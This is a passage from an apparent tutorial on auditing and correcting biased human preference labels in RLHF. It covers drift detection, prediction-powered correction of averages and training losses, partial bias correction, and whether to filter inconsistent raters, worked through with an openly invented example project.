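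That result applies to the fall the test was designed to detect. The sum tends to rise only if accuracy is below about 82.4%, so a category that slips from 87% to 83% could go unnoticed for years. A second CUSUM designed for a fall to 82% would help, but it would take about 690 audits to detect that fall, or 69 weeks at ten audits a week.

The test also needs an accurate baseline. If accuracy in a category was 82% all along but the project assumed 87%, the sum will eventually reach the threshold even though nothing has changed. Fifty initial audits measure an accuracy of 87% only to within about nine points, so each category needs several hundred. After deliberately changing the rules, the workforce or the assistant, the project should check whether the change lowered accuracy before measuring a new baseline and restarting the sum at zero. Otherwise it would accept the lower accuracy as normal.

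## Acting on what the audits show

When an audit finds a context in which raters' labels are biased, the project usually has to deal with the labels it already has and stop its raters from making more like them. Relabelling the affected comparisons or dropping them from training deals only with the existing labels. To improve future ones, the project has to retrain the raters or rewrite the rules they follow.

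| What the audits show | For future labels | For existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is inaccurate in most contexts | Retrain and retest the rater; remove the rater if that fails | Relabel or drop that rater's work |
| One rater is inaccurate in one context | Send that context to other raters | Relabel or drop that rater's work in the context |
| Many raters break the same rule | Rewrite the rule and add examples | Relabel the comparisons that the rule affects |
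| Nearly all raters misjudge the facts in one context | Send the context to specialists | Have specialists relabel a sample, and leave the rest out of training |
| Errors are scattered, but most labels are right | Collect several labels per comparison | Give the labels less weight |
| Experts disagree with one another about values | Decide whose preferences the labels should represent | Keep the disagreement and report it |

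If the project only needs an average, such as how often people prefer one assistant to another, it can correct that average without changing the individual labels.

### What each remedy can fix

Removing a rater helps only if the replacement does better. In the invented project, all 50 raters have the same weakness in the bad category, so dismissing one would change nothing. New recruits from the same vendor would probably share the weakness. Removal makes sense when one rater's whole interval lies below the required accuracy and the other raters' intervals do not.

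When raters have misunderstood a rule, the project should retrain them first, then retest them with items from the test pool it never reveals. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) go further in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studying whether researchers can influence people to express preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. Teaching raters to look up a dose is uncontroversial, but if a project teaches them which tone to prefer, their labels partly reflect the training.

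Specialists should pass the same gold items as everyone else before they take over a context. At six minutes per comparison, they would need 500 hours to relabel all 5,000 comparisons in the bad category, or 100 hours to relabel 1,000. The project would lose little by dropping the other 4,000. If the errors are random, a label's value is roughly proportional to the square of the difference between the percentages of right and wrong labels. That difference is 10 points in the bad category (55 − 45) and 74 points for ordinary labels (87 − 13), so the bad category's 5,000 labels are worth about 5,000 × (10/74)², or 91, ordinary ones. If a misleading cue causes the errors, the labels do harm, because the reward model will learn the cue.

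Giving a whole category less weight mainly limits how far its bias affects scores elsewhere. If 60% of the category's labels favour the confident answer, that share is still 60% when every label counts for a tenth as much, so a reward model flexible enough to treat the category separately can still learn the same preference.

Leaving the category out also has a drawback, because the reward model will still score answers in that category using whatever it learned from other categories. The project should compare those scores with fresh expert judgements before relying on them.

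### Correcting an average

Suppose raters compare assistants A and B 5,000 times and prefer A in 62% of the comparisons. The margin of error from sampling is only 1.3 points, so A appears to have a clear lead. Experts then audit 100 randomly chosen comparisons. In these, the raters chose A 62 times and the experts chose A 48 times. They disagreed on 24 comparisons. The rater chose A and the expert chose B in 19 of them, and the reverse happened in the other five.

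Let $R_i$ be 1 if the rater chose A in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i$ be the same for the expert. With $N$ labels and $n$ audits, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} (E_i - R_i)$$

The first term is 62% and the second is −14%, so the corrected rate is 48%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the second term. Each difference $E_i - R_i$ is −1, 0 or 1, and their variance is 0.24 − 0.14², or 0.22. The standard error is √(0.22/100), or 4.7 points, which gives a margin of about 9 points and an interval from 39% to 57%. The interval includes 50%, so neither A nor B has an established lead. Distinguishing 48% from 50% would take roughly 2,000 audits.

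Like the earlier formula that used audits to correct a model's predictions, this is a form of prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight $w$. If $U$ labels have no audit,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{w}{U}\sum_{i\ \text{unaudited}} R_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} (E_i - wR_i)$$

For any fixed $w$, the estimate is unbiased even if the raters are biased. Setting $w$ to 0 ignores the raters, and setting it to 1 gives almost exactly the correction above.

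In the example, the experts' 100 judgements alone would have a margin of 9.8 points, so the raters' thousands of labels add very little precision. The best weight, about 0.56, lowers the margin to 8.2 points. If raters and experts had disagreed on only four of the 100 comparisons, the margin would have been about 4 points.

The correction depends on random audits by experts who do not share the raters' bias. Most such methods also assume that earlier results do not influence which comparisons people see. This assumption fails when a ranking procedure repeatedly selects the most informative pair of assistants to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to that case.

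An overall correction can also be badly wrong within a context. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 comparisons are medical. Raters choose A in 90% of these, while experts would choose it in 20%. In the other 4,000, raters and experts would both choose A 55% of the time. The overall rates are still 62% for raters and 48% for experts. Subtracting 14 points from each set would put A at 76% in medicine, where it should be at 20%, and at 41% elsewhere, where it should be at 55%. Each set therefore needs its own audits and correction.

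### Why this does not repair the labels

A reward model learns from individual labels, and audits do not show which of the unaudited labels are wrong. If the audits here are typical, about 950 of the 5,000 labels wrongly favour A and 250 wrongly favour B.

Switching 700 randomly chosen labels from A to B would make the share favouring A match the corrected average, but accuracy would fall from 76% to about 71%. Only 31% of the labels favouring A are wrong, so the switch would fix about 215 labels and make about 485 correct ones wrong.

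### Correcting the training itself

A better approach applies the correction to the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. In their work the cheap labels come from an AI judge and the trusted ones from people, but the mathematics is the same if raters supply the cheap labels and experts the trusted ones. Let $\ell(R_i)$ be the loss when the model is scored against the cheap label and $\ell(E_i)$ the loss against the trusted one. The corrected loss is

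$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell(R_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \big[\ell(R_i) - \ell(E_i)\big]$$

This doesn't require knowing which unaudited labels are wrong. A model that favours confident medical answers will predict the raters' preferences well but the experts' badly, and the second term adds that gap to its loss. But the audits must include enough medical comparisons to reveal the gap.

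The theory assumes that the trusted sample covers every kind of answer in the main dataset. If the two sets of answers come from different sources, the method reweights the trusted ones to match the main dataset. Part of the error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate of disagreement between cheap and trusted labels and $n$ is the number of trusted labels, so halving the disagreement halves the number of trusted labels needed to keep that part the same size.

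For their main tests, Xia and colleagues reversed a random 40% of the labels and restored the true label for a random fifth of the comparisons. In another test, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one took the place of human raters. The two models agreed 62% of the time. The table shows how often a language model acting as judge preferred the trained assistant's answer when answers were generated at the less random of two settings.

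| Test | Ordinary training on the mixed labels | Corrected training | Training on trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model's errors | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in the first two tests and about 60% of it in the third. However, the tests used random reversals rather than context-dependent bias, and they relied on trusted labels for a fifth of the dataset, far more than a sparse audit would provide. They also lack a comparison with training on the trusted fifth alone, so they don't show how much the cheap labels contributed. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone.

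### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

With few trusted labels, an unbiased correction can be very noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that, except in a special case, the noise cannot fall below a floor that depends on the number of trusted labels, however many cheap ones the project adds. Their method therefore corrects only part of the bias. At each step of training, it removes a share $a$ of the bias and leaves the rest. With unlimited cheap labels, the best share is

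$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here $B$ is the size of the bias in the training step, $n$ is the number of trusted labels and $S$ is the noise per trusted label that the cheap labels cannot explain. If $B$ is 0.1, $S$ is 1 and $n$ is 100, the method removes half the bias. With 400 trusted labels, it removes 80%.

Frankel and colleagues tested the method on a public preference dataset, with trusted labels for 5% of the training comparisons (about 3,900). Other reward models, which they describe as biased towards particular styles such as length and formatting, labelled the rest. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting reward models on 2,000 held-out comparisons.

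| Agreement of cheap labels with trusted ones | Trusted labels only | All labels pooled | Unbiased correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Partial correction did best in every row, but the last row is puzzling. The cheap labels there came from an untrained model and agreed with people no more often than chance, so in theory the method should have fallen back on the trusted labels. Instead, it beat the trusted labels alone by five points. The margin of error from a test set of 2,000 is only about two points, so something else in the training may have helped, and it may also explain some of the gain in the other rows.

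The method also has a weakness that matters more for auditing, because it balances bias and noise across the whole dataset. Suppose only one of 20 equal categories is biased, with $B$ equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so that $B$ is 0.05 across the dataset. With 100 trusted labels and $S$ equal to 1, the method removes only 20% of the bias. If it were applied to the biased category alone, with that category's five trusted labels, it would remove 83%. This calculation is new and simplified, but it suggests that a project with one known bad context should correct that context separately. Frankel and colleagues report average accuracy, which would barely show the difference.

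### Remedies that need fewer expert labels

If the audits identify the misleading feature, the project can write training examples that oppose it. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose generating contrasting answers that penalise a reward model's preference for the feature. If the feature is confidence in medical answers, an example would pair a cautious, correct answer with a confident, wrong one and mark the cautious answer as better. In some examples the confident answer should be correct, or the model may learn to prefer caution instead. The project must keep these examples out of its gold test pool.

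Another approach lowers an answer's score when the reward model is unsure of it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for doing this with several reward models. If $K$ models give an answer scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty for straying from the assistant's starting behaviour, the cautious score is

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\lambda}\right)$$

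If eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1, the average is 0.6. The cautious score is 0.18 when $\lambda$ is 1 and −0.84, close to the lowest score, when $\lambda$ is 0.1. But if all ten models learned the same bias from the same raters and score the answer at 1, the rule changes nothing. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that groups of models can share failures. The rule might work better after the project has left the bad category out of training, since the models would then be less likely to score it alike.

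Li and colleagues' worst-case training also works without audits, but it assumes a limit on the raters' error. Their theory requires this limit to be smaller than the raters' lowest chance of choosing either answer in any comparison. If raters choose one answer 95% of the time in some comparison, the limit must be under five percentage points, which is too small to cover a severe local bias.

### Should a project remove inconsistent raters?

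All these methods assume that the trusted labels reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses don't. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to test whether a response reflects a stable preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

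In one of the researchers' examples, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another, a person gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, although the requests differed mainly in wording. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

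The most consequential result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters were also stricter, rating harm 13 points higher on average than the inconsistent group. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency can push labels in one direction rather than averaging out.

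The paper does not explain how the published figure was calculated. The detailed analysis repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Across the dataset's 150 prompts, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding these counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The paper also does not report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half of the raters, which would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

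The definition of inconsistency is a bigger problem. The filter compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts. It did not use repeated questions. Suppose two themes each contain mild and severe prompts. A rater who gives the mild ones 10 and the severe ones 90 varies as much within a theme as in a random group, so by this measure their preferences look weak or absent. Someone who gives 90 to everything in one theme and 10 to everything in the other looks perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore remove people who pay attention to severity and keep people who judge by topic.

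The opposing view is based on the same ratings. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that judgements of harm depend on both the prompt and the person. Models tailored to individuals predicted each person's ratings better than models of the consensus did. If the differences between people were pure noise, knowing who gave a rating would not help predict it. Some of the benefit may come from habits, such as always using the top of the scale, but such habits are still stable differences between people. The evidence covers only raters in the United States judging prompts in English.

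Filtering can hide such differences while seeming to improve quality. Suppose 80 of 100 raters consider a joke harmless and 20 find it degrading. Two random raters agree 68% of the time. If the project removes the 20 who disagree with the majority, agreement rises to 100%, but only because the minority's ratings are gone. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted inconsistency among 97 raters, which is some evidence that their filter did not single out a demographic group. But the people it removed were more permissive on average, so the filter favoured less permissive views.

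Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many disagreements are real. They recommend excluding or down-weighting responses only when the evidence suggests that they don't reflect a preference, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves reward models. The practical dispute is therefore about which tests justify removing a response.

### Checks that separate noise from real disagreement

| Check | No settled preference | Real minority view | Different reading of the rule |
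|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the comparison later | Choice often changes | Choice usually stays the same | Choice usually stays the same |
| Reword the question or swap the order of the answers | Choice often changes | Choice usually stays the same | Choice usually stays the same |
| Ask about related cases | Answers form no clear pattern | Answers fit a coherent position | Answers fit, but measure another quality |
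| Ask what the rule means | Not informative | Rater understands the rule as intended | Rater describes a different rule |

The best use of repeats is to ask the dissenters again. Most of the 20 people who objected to the joke will object a second time if they hold a real minority view, but only about four will if every rater has the same 20% chance of objecting on any given day.

Repeated items are riskier for judging individual raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15–20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Suppose a project flags anyone who matches their earlier choice on ten or fewer of 15 repeats. This rule would flag 94% of raters who choose at random and only about 1% of those who repeat their choice 90% of the time. But it would also flag more than half of raters who have a real but mild preference and pick their favourite answer 80%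 of the time. The project should therefore use clear comparisons to look for careless raters, and should not dismiss anyone for being inconsistent on close ones.

Interviews can reveal that raters read a rule differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, for example, while another takes it to mean comforting. Interviewers should ask raters about the rule rather than their past choices, because people often defend choices they never made, as Wu found in an experiment with swapped answers. If the readings differ, the remedy is to rewrite the rule.

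A rater's stable view deserves protection only when the comparison depends on values or taste, since a rater can be consistently wrong about a fact. An "unsure" option also helps if raters don't lose pay for using it, because raters without a preference then don't have to invent one.

### What a project should publish

Ghafouri and colleagues advise publishing the results of consistency checks with the dataset, so that later users can judge its quality. For an audited preference dataset, a useful report would include:

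- every context tested, with its definition and its share of the labels;
- the number of audits in each context and how the project chose them, with random and targeted audits listed separately;
- accuracy and a 95% interval for each context, calculated before any pooling;
- who set the gold answers, how they were qualified, how often they disagreed and what sources they used;
- which labels the project changed, down-weighted or removed, and how the main results differ without those changes;
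- the dates of the audits, the version of the assistant and the version of the rules;
- the contexts and periods that nobody audited.

An extract for the invented project might look like this.

| Part of the data | Labels | Random audits | Labels that were right | 95% interval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5,000 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 76–94% | None |
| Medicine | 5,000 | 50 | 28 (56%) | 42–69% | Specialists relabelled 1,000; the rest left out of training |
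| Labels made after the last audit | 3,000 | 0 | Unknown | 0–100% | Excluded until audited |

The last row matters because a blank is easy to mistake for a pass.
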